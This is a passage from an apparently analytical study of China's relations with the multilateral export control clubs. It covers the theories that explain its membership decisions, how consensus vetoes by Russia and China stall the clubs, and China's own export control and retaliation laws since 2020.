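Medeiros makes the most detailed case for American influence. He spent ten months in China for his history of the years 1980 to 2001, which he later developed into the book *Reluctant Restraint* (2007). American governments used trade rewards and sanctions, and also offered or withheld better political relations.

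American pressure mostly sped up or extended changes that China was already making. China joined the NPT in 1992 mainly because its leaders had come to see the treaty as widely supported and useful to China's security. American pressure mattered more afterwards, when Chinese officials were deciding how strictly to interpret the treaty and whether to write export laws. Medeiros thinks that in a few cases China would probably not have acted without the United States. These include its limits on missile exports and its 1997 promise to end nuclear cooperation with Iran, even though the NPT allowed that cooperation.

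American pressure achieved far more on nuclear exports than on missiles, and Medeiros explains the gap by three conditions inside China:

- **Acceptance of the norm.** Support for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons grew among Chinese officials in the 1990s. Few of them regarded missiles as special weapons, or the missile regime as an international standard.
- **Administrative capacity.** The nuclear industry was small and centralised, so the government could control it. The aerospace industry was much larger and had lasting financial reasons to export.
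- **Foreign policy priorities.** Beijing wanted good relations with Washington, but it also wanted to strengthen Pakistan against India and to limit American arms sales to Taiwan.

Medeiros ranks acceptance of the norm first, because a government that believes in a rule will find the staff and money to enforce it. He puts foreign policy second and capacity last. Foreign policy could still produce sudden concessions, as in 1997, when Chinese leaders gave up nuclear trade with Iran to stabilise relations with Washington.

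He also considers whether China would have changed anyway as it opened to the world, or whether other countries deserve the credit. In the 1980s, Britain and France made nuclear trade conditional on China joining the International Atomic Energy Agency, but they were following the American lead. Israel probably helped to stop the sale of M-9 missiles to Syria. Only the United States kept up the pressure for two decades, and only it imposed sanctions. The argument that China would have changed anyway is weakest for missiles, because hardly any other country was pressing China to change its missile exports.

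One problem is that Medeiros measures acceptance of a norm partly by China's official positions on agreements such as the NPT, and those positions are close to the behaviour he wants to explain. Chinese strategists' views of missiles as weapons are better evidence, because the strategists could have disliked missile proliferation and still rejected the missile regime.

This theory implies that China will join a club when Washington offers something in return and domestic conditions are favourable. The Zangger Committee fits well, since joining helped China unlock nuclear trade with the United States. The Nuclear Suppliers Group fits less well, because Washington had granted that reward years before China applied. The theory also explains why China refused American support in 1998 for joining the missile regime. But it does not easily explain China's 2004 application to that regime, which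 the United States opposed and for which it offered no comparable reward.

### What China could get without joining

Kastner, Pearson and Rector (2016) argue in *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?* that a rising power's behaviour depends on how good its outside option is and on whether others consider its help indispensable. An outside option is what a state can get if it does not join or cooperate.

When a rising power has poor alternatives to an international arrangement, it helps to build or maintain it. When its alternatives are good, its behavior depends on whether the others need it. If they can manage without it, it accepts the arrangement and leaves most of the work to established powers. If they need it, it can threaten to withhold support until it gets better terms.

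A country can therefore behave differently from one issue to the next. *China's Strategic Multilateralism* (2018), a book by the same three researchers, describes China moving from acceptance to investment in Central Asian security, from acceptance to hold-up in global finance, and from hold-up to investment in climate negotiations. *China and Global Governance* (Kastner, Pearson and Rector, 2020) concludes that neither "revisionist" nor "status quo" describes China as a whole.

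They class nuclear non-proliferation mainly as a case of acceptance. On their theory, this means China found the alternatives tolerable and the established powers could maintain the system without much Chinese help. The exception was North Korea, where China invested by hosting talks on its neighbour's nuclear programme.

Many people in Washington observed something similar and complained about it. CNAS's *When it Comes to Nonproliferation, China Has Been a 'Free Rider'* (2014) quotes President Obama's remark that year that the Chinese had been "free riders for the last 30 years". He was talking about Iraq and international security in general.

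The index of Kastner and colleagues' book has an entry for free-riding in the nuclear non-proliferation regime but none for any of the five clubs. So applying the book's theory to them takes some guesswork, starting with what China's outside options were.

China could already trade on good terms before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It had bought reactors from France, Canada and Russia, and the group's demand for full-scope safeguards does not apply to recognised nuclear weapon states. When China did join, grandfathering let it keep supplying a favoured customer. Joining late and on such easy terms looks like acceptance of the group's rules.

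But so does copying a club's control list from outside, as China did with the Australia Group. The theory is about how much a state contributes, and a state can contribute little whether or not it is a member. The theory therefore explains China's effort better than its membership.

The theory works better for missiles. No missile suppliers' club could cut off Pakistan or Iran without China's help, and China could keep selling from outside. If the theory is right, a state in that position will bargain for concessions, and Beijing did try to trade missile restraint for American restraint over Taiwan. Staying outside became less attractive once China lost its American satellite launches, and it applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004. The timing supports the theory, although outsiders have only inferred the motive.

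The theory implies that China would lose interest in Wassenaar as its own industry advanced and it depended less on imports, and Pan's account fits this. But members have no right to each other's technology, so a shortage of foreign machines was never a strong reason to join.

### Whether taking part changed Chinese officials

A third group of researchers argues that governments change by taking part, a process political scientists call socialisation. Diplomats and specialists pick up ideas from their foreign counterparts, and those ideas may slowly change what their own government thinks is in its interest.

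Alastair Iain Johnston has done the best-known work on China. His *Learning versus Adaptation* (1996) distinguishes officials who come to think differently about security from those who only change their tactics. His *Social States* (2008) describes three ways international institutions can influence a newcomer. Its officials may copy the routines they find there, seek approval and avoid embarrassment, or be persuaded by argument.

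The talks on a treaty to ban nuclear tests show the effect of embarrassment. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, describe how China became isolated. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had complained about China's nearby test site, and Japan had frozen grant aid to China.

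China carried out its last test that July and signed the treaty. Its government credited "the appeal of the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states". Concern for China's image clearly mattered, but money was also at stake, since Japan restored the aid afterwards. China's military scientists had serious reservations, which suggests that China gave way even though not everyone was persuaded.

The growth of China's arms control profession is better evidence of learning. Medeiros traces it to the early 1980s, when talks on nuclear trade and China's entry into the International Atomic Energy Agency led people in the nuclear industry to study safeguards. In the 1990s, after American sanctions, several aerospace organisations began to follow the missile regime. Exchanges with American academics helped train the first specialists. In 1997 the foreign ministry set up a department for arms control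 and disarmament.

These specialists helped draft China's export laws and explained to other officials how the rules served China's security. American policy had therefore helped create people who could strengthen acceptance and capacity, Medeiros's first two conditions. This makes socialisation hard to separate from American pressure, since Chinese expertise grew in the same subjects that Washington paid attention to.

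However, contact alone was not enough to change China's missile policy much. The United States had raised missile exports with China persistently since 1987, but Medeiros found that the talks did not convince Chinese policymakers that selling missiles harmed China's security. Most of the talks were bargaining between rivals, which may have made them less persuasive.

China could also stop taking part in an arrangement after years of doing so. It reported its arms trade to a United Nations register from 1993, but did not report in 1998 and 1999, to protest the United States listing American exports to Taiwan.

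The theory has more trouble explaining chemical weapons. China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has taken part in its inspections and meetings ever since, but it has not joined the Australia Group. Taking part in a treaty open to all states may have strengthened China's view that a separate suppliers' club is unnecessary.

### Which countries the members prefer

Whether China joined a club also depended on whether the existing members would admit it. *Who Joins the Club?* (Davis 2025) argues that governments use admission to international organisations to favour their friends, and that political alignment predicts membership better than an applicant's policies or quality of government.

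Davis, a political scientist at Harvard, examined more than 200 multilateral economic organisations for the book *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023). She measured a country's alignment with existing members by their military alliances and by how similarly they voted at the United Nations. Countries closer to the members on either measure were more likely to belong, and trade ties also mattered.

Stone (2023), in *Christina L. Davis. 2023. Discriminatory Clubs*, reports that alliances with the largest member economy predict membership about as well as alliances with the average member. The results also hold for regional organisations and for those supposedly open to every state.

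According to Davis, founders write vague entry rules so they can admit friends quickly and demand more of rivals. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's "factors taken into account" fit this description, but the Australia Group's rules, which allow no exemptions, do not.

These are correlations. Stone points out that allies also tend to share values, economic systems and ideology, any of which might be the real reason they belong to the same organisations. Davis is also cautious about claiming that alliances cause membership.

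India's record supports the theory. The United States drew closer to India after 2005 and backed its entry into the clubs. By 2018 India had joined every main club except the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the only one in which its rival China had a vote.

Other cases fit this pattern less well. The missile regime did not invite Romania to join in October 2004, though Romania had joined NATO that March. Estonia and Latvia, also NATO members, follow the regime's rules without belonging to it. The regime admits members by consensus and Russia is a member, so an applicant may need to get along with the least friendly member as well as the most powerful one.

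China's two applications in 2004 are a more direct test of whether alignment with the United States explains admission. The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China in May, but the Missile Technology Control Regime did not admit it in October. The two groups had mostly the same members, and China was no closer to the United States in May than in October, so alignment alone cannot explain the different outcomes.

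*The Role of Rivals in International Organizations* (Carnegie 2024), a reply to Davis, helps explain the difference. Members have good reason to admit a rival, because they can then restrain it, clear up misunderstandings, influence its officials and avoid dividing the world into competing organisations. They also have good reason to refuse, because the rival may gain strength from membership, cheat, or abandon its reforms once admitted. Carnegie notes that if the case for restraining rivals always prevailed, they would be the first to enter, and generally they are not.

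Carnegie adds that the case for admitting rivals in order to restrain them may apply more to security bodies than to the economic ones Davis mainly studied. The export control clubs are security bodies, so Davis's results may overstate how reluctant their members are to admit a rival. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group during the Cold War, which is hard to explain by friendly relations with the other founders.

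These reasons also carried different weight in each club. American critics feared that joining the missile regime would help China improve its own missiles, but this kind of worry applied less to the nuclear club because China already had nuclear weapons. A rival's chances of admission may therefore depend less on its general relations with the members than on what they think it would gain from joining that club.

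Part of Davis's theory is hard to test. As Carnegie summarises it, members favour countries they are aligned with or wish to be aligned with. Russia's entry into the missile regime in 1995 fits the second description, and China's entry into the nuclear group might too. If the theory can explain both the admission and the exclusion of rivals, neither is strong evidence for it.

### The five clubs compared

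The table extends each theory to all five clubs. Its predictions are therefore looser than those the researchers themselves tested.

| Club and outcome | Pressure and payment | Outside options | Socialisation | Members' choice | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee: joined 1997 | Join to unlock nuclear trade: fits | Accept rules that cost little: fits | Join after five years in the NPT: fits | Delay or refusal: does not fit | Pressure and payment |
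| Nuclear Suppliers Group: joined 2004 | Join for a reward: partly fits, as the main one came earlier | Accept, inside or outside: fits loosely | Join as support for the norm grows: fits | Delay or refusal: does not fit | Medeiros's domestic conditions, with American backing |
| Missile Technology Control Regime: applied 2004, not admitted | Limited pledges, no wish to join: fits until 2004 | Hold out for concessions, then apply as staying out costs more: fits | No wish to join: does not fit the application | Refusal: fits | Outside options before 2004, members' choice afterwards |
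| Australia Group: no confirmed application | No known American offer, so no reason to join: fits | Copy the list and stay outside: fits | Join after years in the chemical treaty: does not fit | Refusal: untested | Outside options, weakly |
| Wassenaar Arrangement: no confirmed application | No known American offer, so no reason to join: fits | Interest fades as industry advances: fits | Interest grows with each round of talks: does not fit | Refusal: untested | Outside options or fear of refusal |

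The outside-options theory appears to fit best, but partly because it rules out so little. It allows China to accept a club's rules with or without joining, so the Australia Group case could hardly have contradicted it. Davis's theory is easier to disprove because it predicts refusal, and it is wrong in two cases. But only the missile regime has clearly left a Chinese application unanswered.

### Two decisions behind every membership

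A state becomes a member only if it applies and the existing members agree, and a government that expects a refusal may never apply.

Suppose a state applies to join a club only if the value it places on membership, multiplied by its estimated chance of admission, is greater than the burden of applying. That burden includes the concessions it must make first and the risk of embarrassment. If the burden is 2, a state that values membership at 10 but thinks its chance is 10% won't apply, because 0.1 × 10 is only 1. A state that values membership at 3 and thinks its chance is 90% will apply, because 0.9 × 3 is 2.7. A list of members can therefore include the second state and omit the first, even though the first wanted to join more.

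Stone points out that for most organisations in Davis's data, researchers can see when a country joined but not whether it applied. The World Trade Organization is the exception, since it records the dates of both application and entry. In its case, Davis and Meredith Wilf found that alliances predicted both who applied and who got in. Stone suggests that even there, countries opposed to the United States might not have applied because they expected a refusal.

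China was outside the missile regime in 1998 because it was unwilling to join, and in 2004 because the members did not agree to admit it. Its non-membership alone is therefore evidence of neither Chinese hostility nor Western exclusion.

For Wassenaar and the Australia Group, the public record does not show whether it was China or the existing members that held back. Evidence that China saw little value in joining would support the theory of outside options, while evidence that it expected a refusal would support Davis. China's talks with both clubs show that it had some interest, but not that it would have accepted the terms or that the members would have offered any.

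China's reactor sales to Pakistan after it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group suggest that it valued its standing in the group, or a vote on the rules, more than the restraint the group asked of it. Membership in a club therefore doesn't show that China was attracted by the club's purpose.

### How little five cases can prove

The four theories contain more possible causes than there are clubs to test them on. Medeiros alone uses four kinds of American policy and three Chinese conditions. With this many causes to choose from, a reader can find a combination that fits every club in hindsight.

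Much simpler rules fit the outcomes just as well as the more elaborate theories. One is that China joins nuclear clubs and no others, which fits all five cases. Another is that China joins clubs with a weapons treaty behind them, which fits every case except the Australia Group. Neither rule explains much, but the five outcomes don't show that the elaborate theories are better.

Chance could also produce a perfect match. Five clubs with two possible outcomes each make 32 patterns. A yes-or-no feature that has nothing to do with China's decisions, and is equally likely to be yes or no for each club, has a 1 in 32 chance of matching China's record exactly. Someone who tried 20 independent features like this would have a 47% chance of finding at least one perfect match.

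The five cases are not independent either. The same few governments dominate every club, and China dealt with several clubs at once. If China held back from Wassenaar because the missile regime refused to admit it in 2004, that refusal influenced both outcomes, and counting them separately exaggerates the evidence.

The order of events in each case is better evidence of China's motives than a count of cases. China joined the Zangger Committee after American negotiators had named membership as a condition for nuclear trade, which is good evidence that the prospect of trade influenced its decision. It applied to join the missile regime without such an offer, so there is also good evidence that inducements were not its only reason for seeking membership. For Wassenaar and the Australia Group, the most useful missing evidence is what members told China in private about its chances of admission.

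## Whether a rival inside disables a club that decides by consensus

The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so when it admitted China in 2004, it gave China a veto that the other members cannot remove without China's agreement. A club can keep an applicant waiting for years, but once it admits a country, members who regret the decision can only work around that country or leave and form another club.

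Russia shows how much a member can change after it joins. Western governments welcomed it into the missile regime and Wassenaar in the mid-1990s, when they thought Boris Yeltsin's Russia was becoming a democracy. Christopher Ford, who ran non-proliferation policy at the US State Department under President Trump, recalls in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (2022) that these governments also hoped membership would draw former communist countries towards Western norms. The United States was reluctant to let Russia into Wassenaar, but agreed after Moscow promised not to sell Iran equipment for reprocessing plutonium. That promise dealt with the main American worry of 1996, but Russia still had its veto when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

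### How one veto changes the odds

Large clubs that decide by consensus can struggle to pass proposals even without a rival inside. Suppose that each of 42 members, the number in Wassenaar, independently objects to 1% of proposals. A proposal passes only if all 42 accept it, so about 66% pass (0.99^42). If each member objects to 2%, about 43% pass. Adding one member that objects to half of all proposals would halve these rates, to about 33% and 21%.

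These numbers are invented, and governments often object to the same contentious proposals, so more proposals pass than the calculation implies. In the extreme case, if all 42 members object to the same 1% of proposals, the other 99% pass. A second rival also does less damage than the first if both object to the same proposals. A Chinese veto in Wassenaar might change little while Russia is blocking new listings, but China could still block them if Russia stopped.

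The share of proposals that pass can also understate the damage a rival does, because the rival will object most to the controls that would hurt it most, and those may be the ones the other members most want.

### What Russia has blocked since 2022

Russia has done the most damage in Wassenaar. It reportedly blocked American proposals to control certain quantum technologies, according to Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes*, a SIPRI review of the clubs' work in 2023. In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister said the Netherlands would propose controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, but that Russia might block them. Members also failed to agree on new controls for additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing.

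Russia has also made the clubs harder to run. In 2023, for the second year in a row, the missile regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group both failed to agree on a public statement after their annual meetings. Several governments volunteered to chair clubs, but Russia seemed willing to accept very few of them, and Brazil ended up chairing these two clubs at once. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the study of CoCom's lessons, adds that Russia has used the information members share to gather intelligence, which critics had feared China would do in the missile regime.

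But the clubs have kept updating their lists, as the table shows. The 2023 entries come from Brockmann and Héau, and the 2025 entry comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

| Club | What members failed to agree | What still passed |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Controls on quantum technologies, chipmaking equipment and additive manufacturing | 2023: new controls on equipment for making certain electronic components. 2025: updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors and seabed surveying equipment |
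| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Public statements in 2022 and 2023 | 2023: new controls on processes for making heavy water, which some reactors use |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Public statements in 2022 and 2023; apparently also a chair for 2024–25 | 2023: limited list changes |
| Australia Group (without Russia) | No comparable deadlock reported | 2023: one more chemical weapon ingredient, dipropylamine |

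Since 2022, progress in Wassenaar has effectively stalled on the most contested new technologies, but not on the list as a whole. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, an article on an electronics industry website, therefore goes too far in describing all progress as "effectively stalled", although the number of changes did fall. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the clubs adopted few changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour made agreement difficult.

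The Australia Group does not include Russia, so it offers a comparison with the clubs that do. It has had no disputes over its chair, because Australia holds the post permanently, but its list changes in 2023 were small too. The comparison is loose, since the group covers chemicals and biological agents rather than quantum computers, but it suggests that excluding Russia would have made the other clubs easier to run without necessarily making their lists grow much faster. SIPRI points out that members can take a long time to agree on a new entry even when Russia doesn't object.

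### China's veto over India

In his 2004 testimony, Wolf said he did not think China would be a "spoiler" inside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, though he cautioned that diplomacy offers no certainties. He cited China's record in the Zangger Committee, Chinese officials' favourable comments on President Bush's proposals, and China's published views on catch-all controls, which seemed close to those of most members. He linked difficulties over India to Russia, not to China.

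Wolf's forecast has been largely accurate for the group's control lists. The public record shows no case of China vetoing a new listing, and China has helped revise the lists. But Wolf did not foresee that China would cause a long dispute over India.

China could have blocked the group's 2008 exemption for India but did not. India applied for membership in May 2016, with American support, and Pakistan applied the same month. At the group's meeting in Seoul that June, China insisted that new members must belong to the NPT. India could join that treaty only by giving up its nuclear weapons, because the treaty recognises no nuclear weapon states beyond the original five. China later proposed that members agree on a standard for all states outside the treaty before considering individual applicants.

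The group's published criteria are looser than China's, but the consensus rule lets any member treat one of them as a strict condition. China has been less strict about the group's rules in its own trade with Pakistan. Its reactor sales and its demand for a common standard both help Pakistan keep up with India.

China's veto may not have been the only obstacle to India's admission. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had resisted the 2008 exemption, and in 2016 members besides China had doubts about admitting a state outside the NPT. But China has been the most prominent opponent, and India remains outside the group. In 2022 Ford described the group as "quite stalemated", particularly over India, and argued that a country with such a large nuclear industry should be inside it. India was still lobbying members in June 2023, when President Joe Biden publicly backed its application.

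The stalemate has done limited practical harm so far. India can already buy nuclear goods under the exemption, and it promised in 2005 to follow the group's guidelines. But it doesn't have a vote, which it could use to keep Pakistan out permanently, so China has a strong reason to insist that the two countries be treated alike.

Other members have held up applicants too, but Italy's veto of India in the missile regime and Russia's reluctance over Estonia and Lithuania in the nuclear group both ended within months. China has blocked India from the nuclear group for ten years, probably because India has nothing to offer that would outweigh China's ties to Pakistan.

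Rivals aren't to blame for every deadlock either. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has still not adopted President Bush's 2004 proposal to require buyers to accept the additional protocol on inspections. Ford complains that suppliers who don't insist on the protocol can use that as a selling point. He names China and Russia among them, but also South Korea, an American ally.

### Getting round the veto

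Members that could not add new items to Wassenaar's list began to control them at home. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Finland and Sweden adopted national controls on some emerging technologies, according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells. These controls differed in wording, legal form and coverage, which made the rules harder for exporters to follow.

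The European Union then found a way to unify them. EU law lets the European Commission update the common list to match commitments that governments have accepted as members of the clubs. On 23 May 2025 all the EU's governments told the Commission they had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". That September the Commission added the items, even though Wassenaar had not. The new list took effect in November, and Britain introduced similar controls on 16 December.

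All the EU countries except Cyprus belong to Wassenaar, so with Britain, 27 of its 42 members adopted broadly the same controls without a Wassenaar decision. This workaround is becoming routine. In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the European Commission asked to keep its power to update the EU list for another five years. In September 2026 it announced the next update, which covers some advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography. These additions come partly from decisions the clubs took in 2025 and partly from EU governments' extra commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The EU published the new list on 19 November, according to *Check your material master*, a guide by the trade software company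 AEB.

Russia's veto therefore delayed these controls more than it prevented them. The first common EU controls on blocked items took effect almost four years after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Wassenaar members outside the EU and Britain do not have to adopt the same controls, so a buyer may still find the goods there.

Governments can also use national discretion to loosen a club's rules. Under the first Trump administration, the United States wanted to amend the missile regime's controls on drones, and many of its partners agreed. Others held up the change, so in 2020 the United States decided for itself when it could set aside the regime's strong presumption against exports. Ford defends this as a way to arm allies threatened by Russia and China. But the decision set a precedent that any member could cite to set aside a rule it finds inconvenient.

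### Proposals for smaller groups

Ford thinks the future lies in "sub-regimes", small groups of like-minded suppliers that work alongside the existing clubs. For controls on semiconductor technology against China, he suggests a group of the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Britain and Taiwan, which makes many of the world's most advanced chips but belongs to none of the four clubs. Other Americans, including former officials and researchers, have proposed an entirely new regime. According to Brockmann and Héau, critics who want to replace or supplement Wassenaar tend to be more concerned with great-power competition than with Wassenaar's stated aim of international stability.

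Governments that agree about a threat can organise quickly. In 2022, 39 states formed the Global Export Control Coalition to coordinate restrictions on Russia and Belarus, according to the 2024 review in SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*. But they were responding to the invasion of Ukraine, and no comparable event has united them against China. Even the embargoes on Russia became less coordinated in 2025, after American policy changed.

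Members of a smaller club also quarrel. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how CoCom's members mistrusted one another despite facing a common enemy. Frustrated with weak enforcement, the United States applied its own controls to companies in allied countries, which caused political crises within its alliances. The study argues that cooperation against China will be harder because America's allies have more trade to lose than the United States and less at stake in the military rivalry.

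The same difficulty affects the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress. The bill proposes working with partner countries to get them to apply American restrictions to their own exports of chipmaking equipment. Some American observers think it would probably fail unless the United States resumes serious negotiations with those partners. In June 2026, soon after members of Congress introduced the bill, SIPRI found that the debate about it had ignored the existing clubs altogether.

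### When a founder loses interest

A founding member can weaken a club without vetoing anything. In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and "significantly curtailed staff-level engagement with foreign governments". SIPRI now says the United States was a leading member of the four clubs "until recently". The second Trump administration has also used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China, which makes it harder for other governments to believe that the controls serve a shared security purpose.

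American disengagement may do a different kind of damage from Russia's vetoes. When Russia blocks a listing, the other members can still adopt it in their own national controls, as many did. But someone first has to identify the technology, draft the technical limits and persuade other governments that the control is worthwhile. The United States proposed the quantum controls, and if its specialists stay away, members may have fewer good proposals to adopt. The loss has not stopped Wassenaar's work, since members updated their list in December 2025, nine months after the reported travel restrictions. One meeting is too little evidence to tell whether the quality or number of proposals has suffered.

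### What the clubs still do

Defenders of the clubs point out that proposals to replace them have failed. SIPRI sees this, and the fact that the clubs still function, as evidence of their unique role. Its latest review, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, found no significant effort to dismantle them in 2025. In August 2026 the head of Wassenaar's secretariat, György Molnár, told a conference on the arms trade that the club held regular discussions with 45 partner countries outside it. In *General Debate Statement* (2026), he called the club's lists "a global standard" and "a public good".

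Molnár was speaking for his own organisation, and a club can survive without doing its job well. But the lists matter to many governments that had no part in writing them, as China's laws show. Wassenaar's meetings also helped members draft the controls that Russia blocked. Members discussed quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing there before adopting controls at home, which probably explains why their national rules are similar.

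The consensus rule also protects what members have already agreed. Russia can block additions to the control list, but it needs every other member's consent to remove an existing entry. A rival therefore does least harm in fields where the important goods change slowly, such as nuclear materials. Where new products appear every year, a list that members cannot extend soon leaves out important ones.

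However, the clubs have stopped growing. India was the last state to join the missile regime (2016), Wassenaar (2017) and the Australia Group (2018). No state has joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2013. Russia's veto cannot be the whole explanation, because Russia does not belong to the Australia Group, which has not grown either.

### Voting rules that would help, and their cost

The clubs could weaken a single rival's veto by requiring two objections to block a proposal instead of one. The table applies this rule to the same invented numbers as before.

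| Membership | Consensus: share that passes | Two objections needed: share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 42 members that each object to 1% | 66% | 93% |
| The same, plus one rival that objects to half | 33% | 79% |
| The same, plus two rivals that always object together, to half | 33% | 47% |

Letting a decision pass when only one member objects would help a great deal against one rival but much less against two that act together. It might have ended Russia's obstruction in Wassenaar if Russia was the only member objecting. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, Russia and China could still block anything they both opposed. India would have been admitted only if no other member had sided with China.

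A three-quarters majority rule would prevent even several rivals from blocking a decision, but outvoted members might not enforce it, because no club can compel a member to refuse a sale. If Wassenaar had listed quantum computers over Russia's objection, Russian companies could have kept exporting them, as they can now. The listing would still have been useful, because the EU and many non-members copy the club's list and could have adopted the controls years earlier.

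More seriously, majority voting would make members less willing to take part. A government may share information and accept common rules partly because no majority can impose a new restriction on its industry. India and Mexico, for example, were wary of the clubs before they joined because they feared losing access to advanced technology. The United States would also have to accept that other members could outvote it.

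Existing clubs need consensus to change their voting rule, so Russia could veto the reform. The other members could avoid that by dissolving the club and founding a new one, as CoCom's members did in the 1990s. The founders could then require two or more objections to block a proposal, and let the other members suspend a country without its consent. But they would have to persuade countries such as India and South Africa to join the new club on terms that protect them less than the current ones do.

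## Whether exclusion led China to build its own export controls

China has never founded a rival export control club, but since 2020 it has built powerful export controls of its own. The timing of these measures suggests that China built them more because the United States stopped selling it advanced technology than because most of the clubs had not admitted it. If exclusion was the reason, then keeping China out had a downside that few people considered in 2004.

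A country excluded from a club has no vote on the rules and no access to notices of refused licences. Denial of technology means a government stops its companies from selling something. Either can happen without the other. Chinese companies bought advanced American chips for years while China was outside Wassenaar, and partners in the missile regime have no right to each other's technology.

### The Export Control Law and the dual-use regulations

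Until 2020, China's export control rules were scattered across its trade, customs and criminal laws and many regulations, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2020). The Export Control Law, which took effect on 1 December 2020, brought them into one framework. China Justice Observer's *Export Control Law of China (2020)* (2020) gives the official English translation.

Much of the law follows club practice. Officials publish lists of controlled items, and exporters apply for a licence and supply a certificate showing who will use the goods and for what purpose. Buyers must promise not to pass the goods on without permission. The law also has a catch-all control for unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. But this control extends to anything that might endanger China's "national security or interest", a much broader test than the clubs use.

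Other powers in the law have little to do with the clubs. Officials can control an unlisted item for up to two years, then renew the control, and can ban exports to a particular country, company or person. Article 48 lets China take countermeasures against a country that endangers its security or interests by "abusing export control measures".

The dual-use regulations of 2024 added detailed procedures and extraterritorial control, so a foreign company that re-exports Chinese dual-use items, or products that contain them, must follow Chinese rules. SIPRI points out that only the United States had done this before, and that China had strongly criticised it. The 2020 law may have borrowed another American idea. It treats giving a controlled item to a foreigner as an export. Hogan Lovells (2020) thought the same wording in a draft resembled the American "deemed export" rule, which covers sharing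 controlled technology with foreigners inside the United States.

### The lists of foreign companies

China keeps several lists of foreign companies. One, which officials call a "control list", names buyers rather than goods, and Chinese exporters need special permission to sell them controlled items. The fine for a large unauthorized sale is 10 to 20 times its value. The 2024 regulations created a separate watch list of buyers that have not cooperated with Chinese checks on how they use the goods. SIPRI compares it to the American Unverified List.

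China's 2020 Unreliable Entity List can bar a company from importing from China and exporting to it. SIPRI likens it to the American Entity List, while DLA Piper compares it to foreign economic sanctions. DLA Piper's comparison is closer, because the American list restricts only what a company can obtain.

China has also used the Unreliable Entity List in disputes unrelated to weapons. In February 2025 it listed PVH, an American clothing group, for allegedly discriminating against products from the Xinjiang region, according to *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, a guide by the law firm Zhong Lun.

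### The laws on retaliation

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets China restrict dealings with foreign companies and people, and requires everyone in China to comply with the restrictions. In 2025 the commerce ministry used it against five American subsidiaries of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean. It has since paused the measures, most recently in an order carried by 凤凰网's *商务部：暂停2025年第6号公告的相关措施2个月* (2026).

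In April 2026 China added a regulation on the security of industrial and supply chains. If a foreign government imposes discriminatory restrictions on China, the State Council can ban or limit trade with that country or charge special fees. It can also punish a foreign company that cuts off a Chinese partner in a way that harms China's supply chains. Zhong Lun warns that officials might even treat moving a production line from China to Southeast Asia as a violation.

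Six days later China issued a second regulation, this one against foreign laws that it considers unlawfully extraterritorial, though it now enforces extraterritorial rules of its own. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) describes both regulations as expanding China's tools against foreign sanctions and export controls.

### How China has used its controls

China's controls on critical minerals usually require exporters to get a licence, whatever the destination. SIPRI identifies the measures against the United States and Japan as the main exceptions. The table lists China's main measures with the events that shortly preceded them or that China gave as its reason.

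| Date | Chinese measure | Related event |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Puts Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon company on the Unreliable Entity List | American arms sales to Taiwan |
| August 2023 | Requires licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in chips | American controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, October 2022 |
| 3 December 2024 | Bans certain dual-use exports to the United States | New American chip controls, 2 December |
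| 4 April 2025 | Requires licences for seven rare earths and bans dual-use exports to 16 American entities | American tariffs, 2 April |
| 9 October 2025 | Widens its rare earth controls and applies them abroad | Expanded American company blacklist, 29 September |
| January–February 2026 | Bans dual-use exports to Japanese military users and lists 40 Japanese entities | Remarks on Taiwan by Japan's prime minister |
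| April 2026 | Bans dual-use exports to seven EU entities | Arms sales to Taiwan, and EU sanctions the day before |

China has also used the lists more often, adding four companies to the Unreliable Entity List in 2024 and more than 50 in 2025.

Companies that China was not targeting have suffered too. In a 2025 survey, European importers complained of long waits and unclear rules. Chinese officials asked how importers would use the materials, and sometimes requested photographs of production lines. SIPRI says the licensing requirements amounted to a ban in some cases. At the end of 2025, China began granting general licences for rare earths, which made some of this trade easier, although reports suggested that China applied the rules selectively.

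China also uses its export controls for reasons other than retaliation. In a report funded by the Dutch foreign ministry, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues say that the war in Ukraine pushed China to control exports of certain drone technologies. Such controls are closer to the clubs' original purpose than retaliatory ones are.

### What China has suspended until January 2027

China suspended many of these measures in November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. In November 2026 it extended the suspensions by two months. The suspensions cover separate packages with different end dates, although some headlines described them as a pause in China's controls on critical minerals.

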